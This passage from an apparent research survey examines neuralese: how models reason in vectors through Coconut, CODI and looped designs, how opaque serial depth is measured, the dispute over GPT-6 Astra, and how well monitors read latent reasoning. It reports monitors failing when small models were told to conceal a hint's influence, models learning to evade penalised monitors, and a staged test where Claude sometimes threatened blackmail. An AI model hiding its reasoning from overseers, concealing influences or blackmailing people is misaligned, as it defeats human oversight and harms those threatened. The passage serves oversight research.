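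HunterJay and Byrnes could both be right about different jobs. An agent that answers a company's phones mostly needs information, and Byrnes himself thinks that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do a day's programming without learning anything new. It is less clear who is right about AI research. HunterJay argued that many improvements there still require few new concepts, so models with fixed weights might automate it. If Byrnes's objection applies to AI research, the agents that would benefit most from updating their weights as they work would be those building the next generation of AI, and their work is among the most important to oversee.

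*Position* (2026), a paper on modular memory, proposes a middle course, in which experience goes first into the context, then into a store of memories, and only occasionally into the weights. HunterJay also expects developers to solve weight-based learning eventually, and notes that releasing new models frequently would come to resemble it. A company that trained the lessons from its agents' notes into a new model every 50 days could test each version before release, but if it did so every hour, the weights would no longer be fixed in practice.

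### What companies gain from a readable, fixed system

Readable reasoning helps developers make better products as well as safer ones. When a model misunderstands an instruction, its CoT may show where it went wrong, and researchers can use this to design further training. The survey's author later called this one of the stronger reasons to expect companies to keep reasoning readable. Customers benefit too, but only if the company lets them see the reasoning. One user reported switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its visible reasoning made it much easier to write effective prompts, although he had no reason to think the model was more intelligent.

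Some existing safeguards also depend on readable text. According to the survey, Anthropic's misuse classifiers monitor what a model writes, and one of OpenAI's methods for teaching models to follow safety rules trains them on written reasoning. A company that switched to reasoning in vectors would have to rebuild such systems. Finally, the survey argues that companies value readable reasoning for safety, though probably not enough to outweigh a large gap in performance.

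Fixed weights also have commercial advantages. If every customer uses the same model, an engineer can fix a fault once for everyone, and the provider can process many customers' requests together on the same chips. HunterJay asks what would happen to this efficiency if each customer had its own weights, and who would retrain them whenever a better model appeared. Notes can move to the new model immediately. They also let a business keep confidential information out of the weights, where it would be hard to find and remove. Xu and colleagues criticize text memory, but they describe external stores as reversible, auditable and safe to deploy.

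Testing gives companies another reason for caution. The 2025 keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out that many methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single model that doesn't change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends bounded and legible updates, so that overseers can read what an agent has learned and remove those updates if the agent drifts too far from the version they tested. It also expresses the hope that companies won't release agents with unbounded updates to the public. Businesses that must answer to auditors have their own reasons to want updates kept bounded.

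These incentives protect some properties better than others. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its model from customers' use as often as every five hours, so customers can share the same weights even as those weights change. Companies can also give each customer an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a shared model, and keep some of the efficiency of sharing. One reader of HunterJay's essay suggested that firms do little specialised training today mainly because general models improve so quickly that the training soon goes out of date. If progress slowed, that reason for leaving weights alone would weaken.

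### The factual questions in dispute

The people who expect these properties to last and the people who expect them to disappear part on at least seven questions:

1. How much would a leading model gain from long reasoning in vectors? Small models have gained modestly from short recurrence, and a large gain would outweigh most of the commercial reasons for text.
2. Can developers train long recurrence at an acceptable cost, either from the start or by converting a model that already reasons in text?
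3. Do extra loops soon stop helping?
4. Can a model with fixed weights learn a new field from notes well enough to extend it? Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would be a direct test.
5. Can weights absorb new lessons for months without losing old ones? *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes the matter as undecided even for simple facts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that a solution may be closer than people assume, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports a prediction by Sholto Douglas of Anthropic that a satisfying one would arrive in 2026.
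6. Will agents' notes stay readable once training rewards them for being short and useful to other agents?
7. How much performance will companies and their customers give up for a system they can debug and audit? Promises made while text is still competitive reveal little about this.

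## Reasoning in vectors instead of text: how it works and how far it has come

Developers have two main ways to let a language model reason more before it writes. They can feed the model's final vector back in as its next input, in place of a token, or they can run some of its layers several times before each token. The choice matters for oversight because the first method can pass vectors from one position to the next in an unreadable chain of any length, whereas looping through layers normally stops when the model writes its next token.

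Researchers have tried both designs in small models for years. Few people outside the field paid much attention until the reports about GPT-6 Astra.

### How Coconut feeds a vector back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method from researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego. An ordinary model picks a token, then feeds that token's vector into its bottom layer. With Coconut, the model skips the token and feeds its top-layer vector directly back in.

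After the model reads a question, a special marker switches it into latent mode. Its top-layer vector at the marker becomes the input at the next position, where the layers produce another top-layer vector to use as the input at the position after that. After a fixed number of these steps, six in the maths tests, a second marker switches the model back to ordinary text and it writes its answer. Hao and colleagues call each of these vectors a continuous thought.

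A model that has only ever received word vectors as input can't do this without training, so Hao and colleagues first trained the model on complete written solutions, then removed the written steps gradually. They replaced the first step of every solution with one or two continuous thoughts and trained the model to produce the rest. They then did the same with the second step, and continued until each solution contained only continuous thoughts and the final answer. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so a continuous thought had to help the model predict that text but didn't have to encode the step it replaced.

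The researchers used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as their base model. They tested it on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, and on ProsQA, which contains logic puzzles where the model has to find a path through a network of invented categories.

| How the model reached its answer | Maths (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
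| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| The same gradual training, with blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Answer only, with no reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On the puzzle task, blank tokens did almost as well as vectors, so most of the gain must have come from the gradual training rather than from reasoning in vectors. The vectors helped more in maths, where Coconut beat the blank tokens by ten points. It still scored almost nine points below written reasoning, though it needed only about a third as many tokens.

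Hao and colleagues also argue that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a sentence commits the model to one. In one puzzle, they interrupted the model after a single continuous thought and made it continue in words. It gave the highest probability, 0.33, to one of four branches. When they interrupted it after two continuous thoughts, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. The first thought had apparently still represented several branches. However, the blank-token result suggests that the model didn't need the vectors to solve these puzzles.

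Without the gradual training, Coconut did no better than a model that answered immediately. The model learned to reason in vectors only because it had written solutions to start from. This fits the argument that developers have no existing examples of vector reasoning to train on, but it also suggests that they could start with written reasoning and then remove it.

Later research has mostly used small models. CODI, a related method from 2025, trains a model to reason in vectors by matching its internal states to those of another model that writes its reasoning out. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces both methods in models with at most 4 billion parameters.

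### How recurrent-depth models reuse layers

A model with recurrent depth still outputs text but does more computation before each token. The idea goes back at least to 2018. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, the model that did most to revive it. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers, and was trained on an American government supercomputer.

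The first two layers turn the text into vectors. The middle four form a block that the operator can run any number of times. The last two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. On each loop, the block receives its own previous output and the vectors from the first two layers, so the original text stays available throughout. The first loop has no previous output, so the block starts from random numbers. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

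Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32, so that the model would work with different numbers of loops. They needed three attempts to train it at full size. In the first, the looping made the vectors at different positions in the text nearly identical, and the model stopped improving. In the second, the model learned to ignore what earlier loops had produced and predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt succeeded after they changed how the layers rescale their vectors and used smaller training steps. Training instability is a real problem for recurrent models, but this academic team solved it with fairly ordinary adjustments.

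The finished model's scores depended heavily on how many loops it ran. It solved no GSM8K problems with one loop and 42% of them with 32, under the more lenient of two scoring rules. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it came close to its best score with about eight loops. When Geiping and colleagues let the model move on to the next token as soon as its predictions stopped changing, it used about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

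Huginn beat an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters from mid-2024, which solved 29% of the same problems, but lost to that model's successor, which solved 66%. However, training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the middle block only once. When both had trained on the same amount of text, Huginn solved 10% of the problems and the other model solved 2%. But Huginn did far more computation on each token, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of looping from the benefit of more computation.

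In the GSM8K test, Huginn also wrote out its working. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn with more loops but no written steps, and the model did significantly worse. Looping helped Huginn make better use of written reasoning but was a poor substitute for it.

### Bigger models, fewer loops

Looped models have since become larger and more practical, mostly by looping less. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, explains several of them. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a Chinese model released in July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass improved the model slightly but made training slower and less stable.

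| Design | Parameters | Computation between written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | GPT-2 at first, later up to 4 billion | Seven full passes in the maths tests |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 132 layers at 32 loops |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 192 layers |
| Nanbeige4.2 | 3 billion | 44 layers |
| SMELT | Up to 54 billion | One and a half times the model's own layers |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | 1 billion | No fixed limit, because vectors carry on from token to token |

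Extra loops take time and memory during use as well as training. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each loop adds another full pass through the shared layers, and standard software stores a separate set of intermediate results for each one. A model with 50 loops would therefore need about 50 times the memory for the looped part. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could keep only four sets, overwriting the oldest, and score no worse in a conversation test. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between their two passes and got a worse model. The extra memory may be avoidable, but the extra time is not, unless the model loops only where needed.

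Some designs vary the number of loops by token. Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, trains a small component called a router to decide how many passes each token gets. The looped model did worse than an ordinary model at the smallest size tested, but at larger sizes it matched and often outperformed the ordinary model, especially on small training budgets.

SMELT, from September 2026, offers some of the best evidence on whether loops are worth the extra computation. Its developers used a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks. They ran the middle half of the layers twice, narrowed the vectors to offset the added computation, and added experts to bring the parameter count back up. According to Raschka, they estimate that this design reaches the same accuracy at predicting text with 6.8% to 18% less training computation. That is far below the 50%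 to 90% savings that Kahn cited in the reporting on Astra. The estimate comes from fitted curves, so it may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

Looping provides only some of the benefits of adding layers. Raschka describes experiments from 2025 that measured memory and reasoning separately. In these experiments, looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step maths problems.

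Raschka adds that the models Wang and colleagues built no longer wrote shorter reasoning after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The shorter text was therefore not a stable sign that reasoning had moved into the vectors.

### Why rewards suit loops better than continuous thoughts

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to a design like Coconut than to a looped model. When a model reasons in text, it picks each token partly at random, so sixteen attempts at a problem usually take sixteen different routes, and training can reinforce the successful ones. Coconut computes its continuous thoughts without randomness, so repeated attempts at the same question would produce the same vectors, and the developer would have no successful variation to reward. Adding random noise to the vectors might solve this, but the noise would have to be large enough to produce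 different ideas and small enough to leave the reasoning intact.

A looped model still picks a token after its final loop, so the usual reinforcement learning methods work with little change. Raschka describes Astra as a reasoning model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. If Astra is also looped, a leading company has already combined looping with reinforcement learning at very large scale. That would be good evidence that a few loops are practical, but little evidence about whether the same training works on long chains of vectors.

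### Measuring opaque serial depth

These designs can be compared by their opaque serial depth, a measure that Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed in a 2026 Google DeepMind paper. They define it as the length of the longest chain of calculations, each using the result of the one before, that never passes through anything readable.

For the 100-layer model from the earlier examples, again counting each layer as one step:

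- If the model reasons in text, the depth is 100.
- If half the layers run four times, the depth is 50 + 4 × 50 = 250.
- If the model takes 1,000 continuous steps, each through all 100 layers, the depth is 1,000 × 100 = 100,000.

Writing more text changes neither of the first two numbers, whereas the third grows for as long as the model keeps going without text.

Counting layers is only a rough method, because one layer contains many dependent calculations and new designs make it unclear what a layer is. Redwood Research instead breaks the network down into simple operations that each combine two numbers. For a standard Transformer, the depth is then roughly

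layers × (4 × log₂ of the vector's length + log₂ of the text's length + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. The Aether survey, which counted about five operations per layer, would give the same model a depth of only 500. A threshold such as the survey's 10,000 operations therefore makes sense only with the survey's own way of counting. Applied to Redwood's numbers, it would class some ordinary models as neuralese.

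Redwood finds that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 on its measure, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth in open models has hardly grown in recent years because developers have added computation by letting models write for longer. Even just doubling depth through loops would match years of growth at the usual pace.

For this measure, Redwood counts outputs as readable only if the model first learned to produce them from material people can understand, and developers have not added new symbols with no human meaning or turned ordinary tokens into a code for vectors. The rule deliberately ignores most later training, so a model whose written reasoning had become gibberish through reinforcement learning would keep its low depth score. Low depth therefore limits how much a model can work out between tokens, but it doesn't guarantee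 that anyone can follow the tokens.

A high depth score can also mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it performs a long sequence of very small calculations, and Redwood regards this as a flaw in the definition of depth. Redwood is more concerned about Kimi-K3, another open Chinese model, whose depth per layer is also unusually high because of a component called Gated DeltaNet. Evidently, depth can rise even in a model that nobody describes as looped.

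One advantage of the measure is that a company can calculate it from a model's design before training starts. For a model that varies how many loops it runs, Redwood thinks the maximum depth it reaches in practice matters most.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The Information, a technology news site, published its report on Tuesday 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra. According to the summary in Hashim's (2026) *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI had built the model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The technique was recurrent depth. The report also raised the possibility that others would follow. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, an article on the Turkish news site Mynet, cites TechCrunch's account that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique.

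Greenblatt gave his warning about the worst development to date in response to this report, before OpenAI had given any details. He noted that the recurrence appeared to be limited. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, shared his worry that OpenAI could later increase the recurrence massively. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called the news very bad if true, because he had expected written reasoning to provide much of the evidence that would persuade companies and governments to act.

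Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He wrote that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race to build models that can't be monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that several other OpenAI researchers also criticised The Information and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping.

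The Astral Codex Ten post *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains this with a small example. Suppose a model has four layers and runs the second and third three times. The data then pass through eight layers in total, so the model can do no more unreadable steps in a row than an ordinary eight-layer model. If GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra ran the equivalent of 180, OpenAI could have reached the same depth by building a model with 180 layers, and few people would have objected. The layer counts for GPT-4 and Astra are illustrative, as OpenAI has not disclosed the real ones.

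If Pachocki's statement is accurate, it rules out neuralese in Astra as OpenAI runs it. A model that passed vectors from token to token would get deeper with every token and soon exceed any fixed multiple of GPT-4's depth. But the statement leaves open how many loops Astra uses, whether it could run with more, and how many its successor will have. Outsiders also can't check the claim without knowing the depth of both models.

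It doesn't quite confirm that Astra is looped, either. Raschka points out that OpenAI could have doubled the depth with ordinary layers. The week after the release, he wrote that OpenAI had not officially confirmed looping, though he thought it highly likely. The researchers' remark that they had limited their use of looping is hard to explain if they didn't use it at all.

Several critics changed their minds about Astra after Pachocki's reply. Larsen called the reply great news and the increase in depth minor, but urged companies to go no further. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low for now and asked him to help set an industry standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said he was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but that a slide towards large numbers of loops would be very bad. The original alarm was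 mostly about where looping could lead, which Pachocki's statement about present models couldn't settle.

OpenAI disputed the report about its new technique, but OpenAI's Pachocki told journalists that monitoring what models think would keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, which OpenAI attributes mainly to greater capability rather than to the architecture.

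### Forecasts of neuralese and their record

The best-known forecast comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and others published in 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company gives its leading model "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027, which lets the model pass rich internal vectors back to itself as well as write notes in text. When The Information's report appeared, Larsen took it as a sign that events were moving faster than the scenario. That reading no longer held after Pachocki's reply, because a modest number of extra layers per token is a much smaller change than the one *AI 2027* describes. The scenario's date has not yet arrived.

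*By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, defines neuralese more exactly. To count, a model's architecture must let an activation pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming a discrete state such as a token. The model must also be state of the art, meaning roughly one of the best three to five, and in real use, either publicly or inside a company.

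Limited recurrence fails the test because of the words "arbitrary number". A model that runs its layers twice before writing each token has to convert its activations into a discrete choice after every two passes. Coconut would qualify if it were among the best models, because its design doesn't limit the number of continuous thoughts. A model that writes readable text throughout but also feeds vectors back into its lower layers would also qualify.

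The boundary is less clear for a model like Huginn. Taken literally, its architecture lets the operator choose any number of loops, even if everyone who uses it stops at 32. Whether a looped model from a leading company counts could then depend on whether its loop limit is part of the design or only a setting.

Huginn also shows that the technical step from loops to neuralese can be small. Geiping and colleagues tried starting each token's loops from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers. This required no retraining and saved one or two loops per token. It also created a chain of vectors running through the whole text, which would count as neuralese under the market's definition. The chain may have carried little information, since Huginn's training encouraged the model to reach the same result from any starting state. A company that wanted long reasoning in vectors would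 have to train the model to use such a chain, which is still difficult.

The market has had too few traders for its prices to mean much. At the end of October 2025, it gave a 28% chance of neuralese by January 2027. By mid-December that had risen to 38%, with a 50% chance by July 2027 and 87% by January 2030. Only about seven people appear to have traded in it, so one confident person could have moved the price that far.

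In February 2026, a second Manifold question, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, stood at 70% for the end of 2030, with 22 traders. It is looser than the first question and has a later deadline, yet its probability was lower. However, it depends mainly on whether people can still follow the model's thinking, and it requires a model with millions of users. A company could satisfy only the first question by adding a vector connection between tokens while keeping the written reasoning readable.

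## Whether reasoning in vectors can be read

When a model reasons in vectors, its developer can still save every vector it computes. How much harder oversight becomes depends on how well researchers can interpret those vectors. In small models they have interpreted a good deal, but mostly when they already knew what to look for.

### Ways to recover meaning from activations

The simplest method, called the logit lens, is to project a vector onto the vocabulary. At the top of a Transformer, a fixed table of numbers converts the final vector into a score for every token. Researchers can apply the same table to a vector from a lower layer, or to one of Coconut's continuous thoughts, and list the tokens with the highest scores. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that the top token is the one the model would write if the remaining layers changed nothing. The method requires no training, but it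 works less well in early layers and returns only single tokens, so it may miss a concept that has no one-word name.

A second method is to train a probe on activations from cases that researchers have labelled, such as answers that did or didn't depend on a hint. A probe can find patterns that don't correspond to any word. However, it detects only the behaviour in its training examples, and it may pick up information that the model stores but doesn't use.

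The most ambitious method is to train a model to describe activations in sentences. Some versions train a model to answer questions about an activation. Others train one model to describe an activation so fully that another can rebuild it from the description. Sentences can express relationships that a list of tokens can't. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) warns that these methods require more resources and may produce explanations with no basis in the activations. An overseer would need an independent way to check a description before acting on it.

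### Looking for the expected steps

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried vocabulary projection on Coconut and CODI. Both models were based on the smallest version of GPT-2 and used six continuous thoughts per question.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed the vectors by cutting the latent stage short and seeing whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models usually gave the same answer without any vectors. This fits the earlier finding that blank tokens did almost as well as vectors on ProsQA. On grade-school maths, the models typically needed half to two-thirds of their vectors to settle on an answer, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe used maths to test whether the vectors could be read.

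In one problem, the model must work out how long Carmen spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus if each crossword takes her 10 minutes and each sudoku takes 5. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position and searched backwards from the answer. After finding 70, they looked for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then for the numbers that produce them. They could also use numbers from the question. They found the whole solution in Coconut's vectors for this problem.

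| How often the search found a complete valid solution | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 93% | 71% |
| Correct answers, without using numbers from the question | 65% | 8% |
| Wrong answers | 36% | 24% |
| Correct answers to two-step problems | 99% | 85% |
| Correct answers to four-step problems | 79% | 50% |
| Correct answers to five-step problems | 38% | 20% |

The control was a search for solutions taken from other problems of the same length. Even with five tries per problem, it found one only 7% of the time in Coconut and 2% in CODI, so the ten tokens don't match just any solution. The five-step results come from only 13 problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI. Some of the failures also came from the search itself. In one case, the model apparently added three numbers in a single step where the expected solution took two steps.

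Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that these models mostly follow the ordinary steps in compressed form when they answer correctly. That is encouraging, but the search worked only because the researchers already had the solutions. Someone monitoring an agent wouldn't have them, and would care most about cases where the agent did something unexpected. The search usually failed on the wrong answers, which are the closest match to those cases.

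### The loss depends on the task and the monitor

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written and latent reasoning in versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. Each had learned to reason in text, with CODI, or with SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI with a decoder trained to turn each vector back into the written step it replaces.

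The researchers added a hint to each question in the form of a user's guess, such as "I think the answer is 1020". The guess was always correct. An answer counted as relying on the hint only if the model answered differently without it, so a monitor couldn't detect reliance just by checking whether the answer matched the guess. Some models made little or no use of the hints at first, so the researchers trained all the models to use them and saved versions that relied on them to different degrees.

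Each monitor's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen answer that relied on the hint as more suspicious than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. In the table, the first number in each pair is the average score on questions like those used to train the monitor, and the second is the average on a different dataset.

| What the monitor read | Maths | Common-sense questions |
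|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and answer | 0.92, then 0.89 | 0.68, then 0.64 |
| CODI's final answer only | 0.81, then 0.81 | 0.78, then 0.64 |
| CODI's vectors, projected onto words | 0.89, then 0.83 | 0.77, then 0.63 |
| Activations of the text-reasoning model (probe) | 0.91, then 0.91 | 0.81, then 0.76 |
| Activations of CODI (probe) | 0.90, then 0.87 | 0.91, then 0.74 |
| Activations of SIM-CoT (probe) | 0.90, then 0.85 | 0.78, then 0.53 |

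In maths, written reasoning helped reveal when the model relied on the hint, because the model's answer often conflicted with the last step it had calculated. This happened in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of other cases. Projecting CODI's vectors onto words recovered most of this advantage.

On common-sense questions, written reasoning helped the monitor little, because a model can write plausible support for several options. The reasoning did not mention the chosen option in only 26% of hint-reliant answers, compared with 7% of other answers. To test this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind hint-reliant answers with reasoning from unrelated questions, and the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

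How much a monitor lost when reasoning moved from text to vectors therefore depended on the task and on what the monitor could read. Monitors that read reasoning in text did clearly better than those that saw only the final answer in maths, but not on common-sense questions. A probe reading the model's activations usually did at least as well as a monitor reading text, whether the model reasoned in text or in vectors.

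Probes on latent reasoning lost more of their performance on new data than the probe on written reasoning did. When the common-sense questions came from another dataset, the score fell by 0.05 for the probe on the text-reasoning model, by 0.17 for the probe on CODI, and almost to the level of guessing for the probe on SIM-CoT. An ordinary language model reading the written maths reasoning scored 0.87 on the new dataset, though it had only been told what to look for and hadn't been trained on labelled examples. All the monitors that did well on latent reasoning needed such examples, which wouldn't exist for a kind of misbehaviour nobody had seen before.

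SIM-CoT's decoder didn't solve this problem. On common-sense questions it mostly repeated a fragment beginning with "People", and on maths questions it helped less than simple projection. Training a decoder to reproduce written steps evidently doesn't guarantee that it will usefully describe what led to the answer.

The probes in the table read the model's activations as it gave its answer, when a trace of the hint could remain regardless of how the model had reasoned. Detecting that trace is much easier than following a long plan. Ferreira and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which probes on the continuous thoughts themselves detected misaligned reasoning, even when the output looked harmless. But the model's developers had deliberately built in this misalignment, so they knew which cases to use as training examples for the probes.

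### Looped models that still write out their reasoning

In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested whether extra loops make the reasoning that a looped model still writes less informative. They did not try to read the vectors.

The researchers ran two Ouro models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, on eight kinds of task, using four, six and eight loops. Each question came with a decisive piece of information, such as a user's correct guess, and a monitor judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged using it. In some tests, the researchers also told the model to conceal the information's influence.

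The score allows for successes that didn't need the hint. Suppose a hint raises a model's success rate from 40% to 80%. At least half of its successes then depend on the hint, so the monitor should flag at least half of them. If it flags only 30%, the score is 30 / 50, or 60%.

When the smaller model was told to conceal the hint, it became harder to monitor on three kinds of task as its loops increased from four to eight. Its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. CoT monitoring showed no consistent decline on the other five kinds of task. In the examples the researchers examined, the model at four loops often wrote that it was aiming for the user's guess. With more loops, it was more likely to present the guess as a check on its own work or not mention it.

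The models wrote about as much at eight loops as at four, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain the declines, and neither does failing more of the tasks. The extra loops may have moved important reasoning into vectors. But the declines occurred when the models had instructions to conceal something, so the loops may instead have made them better at following those instructions. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. Four is also Ouro's default number of loops, so the result may not apply to a model designed for eight.

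The researchers also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the hint, it averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in training and ability, but it shows that running layers twice doesn't have to make written reasoning much less useful.

### What ordinary models compute silently

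Ordinary models also take some reasoning steps within each pass through their layers, without writing them out. Gurnee and colleagues studied these steps in Anthropic's Claude models with a new method, the Jacobian lens. It corrects the logit lens for changes in a model's internal format from layer to layer.

For each layer, they measured how a small change in its vector affects the top-layer vectors at the same and later positions, then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix, J, that translates the layer's vectors into the format used at the top. The token scores for a vector h are then

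softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm rescales the vector, W is the model's usual table for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the vector tends to make the model write at some point, though not necessarily next.

In one prompt, Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps are stronger evidence than a successful probe, because they show that the model uses what the researchers decoded.

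The method also works for slightly longer chains. While Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. When the researchers removed the strongest word-like patterns from Sonnet 4.5, its performance on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero, but it could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions. Its maths held up much better with written reasoning than without, which supports the view that text serves as working memory.

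These findings show that large models can reason silently for short stretches in a form that people can partly read. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the patterns behind this reasoning emerged during training and were not designed. They can also show things that the output leaves out. In a staged test of whether Sonnet 4.5 would resort to blackmail, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in these patterns before the model had written anything. It normally behaved well, but when the researchers suppressed the patterns for those words, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

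The patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and some behaviour doesn't depend on them. When researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues say a harmful behaviour might bypass the patterns too if training had made it routine, so they don't claim that monitoring the patterns is enough. A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to one another. An overseer who saw "backup", "delete" and "user" couldn't tell whether an agent was protecting a user's backup or planning to delete it.

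### Whether the results would hold for larger models

The main objection to the optimistic results is that Coconut and CODI learned to reason from written steps, so finding the same steps in their vectors isn't very surprising. If a company trained a large model only on whether its final answers were correct, nothing in that training would favour human-like steps over a more efficient method that nobody understood. Mallen expects models to drift towards such methods.

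Results from the small models give the objection some support. Recovery fell as problems got longer, and the search found far fewer numbers in CODI, which copies written steps less directly than Coconut does. But copying written steps more closely doesn't always make a model easier to monitor. SIM-CoT was trained on each individual step and was no easier to monitor than CODI.

The Claude results show that a model's internal reasoning can remain readable even when the model is large and has had extensive later training. They are weaker evidence about neuralese, because Claude must return to text after every pass. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude's internal patterns may resemble words because its inputs and outputs are mostly words, and they predict that models able to generate images might develop a visual equivalent. By the same logic, patterns that resemble words would be less useful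 to a model that spent thousands of steps reading its own vectors.

Looped models let researchers test whether latent reasoning can be read when a model hasn't been trained to imitate written steps directly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes building latent reasoning into Ouro's pretraining, and Huginn also learned to use its loops while predicting text. Evidence on whether Huginn's loops can be read is mixed. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project, found that the loops sometimes showed the model gradually improving its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite another study in which projection became less meaningful as depth increased.

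The objection is therefore serious for models that reason at length in vectors, but weaker for models that run a few loops and then write a token. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether the signals they found would persist under reinforcement learning. They also note that models can learn to evade monitors when training penalises what the monitors detect.

To test the objection, researchers could make two copies of a model that has learned latent reasoning from written solutions. They would train both copies on the same problems, with the same reward for correct answers, but would also require one copy's vectors to encode the written steps. They would repeat the test with models of several sizes and with longer chains of vectors.

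The researchers would have to choose problems that the models couldn't solve without their vectors, and that had a known intermediate result every solution must use. At regular intervals, they would try to recover that result from the vectors with projection, probes and trained descriptions. They would also replace it with another value and check whether the answer changed as expected. Some probes should be built at the start of training and left unchanged, to show whether old monitors still work after the model changes.

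If the objection is right, the copy trained only on results should become harder to read as its accuracy improves, especially at larger sizes. If both copies stayed equally readable, the existing findings from small models would be a much better guide to future systems. Researchers would first have to add enough randomness to the vectors for reinforcement learning to work. Universities could run the experiment on models with a few billion parameters, but only a company with a leading model could test whether the outcome holds at the size that matters most.

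## Whether capability or architecture makes reasoning harder to monitor

A model can become harder to monitor without reasoning at length in vectors. If it can do more of a task within each pass through its layers, it needs to write down less of its reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed a decline in monitorability, but Astra also reportedly uses some recurrent depth, so people disagree about whether the new architecture caused it.

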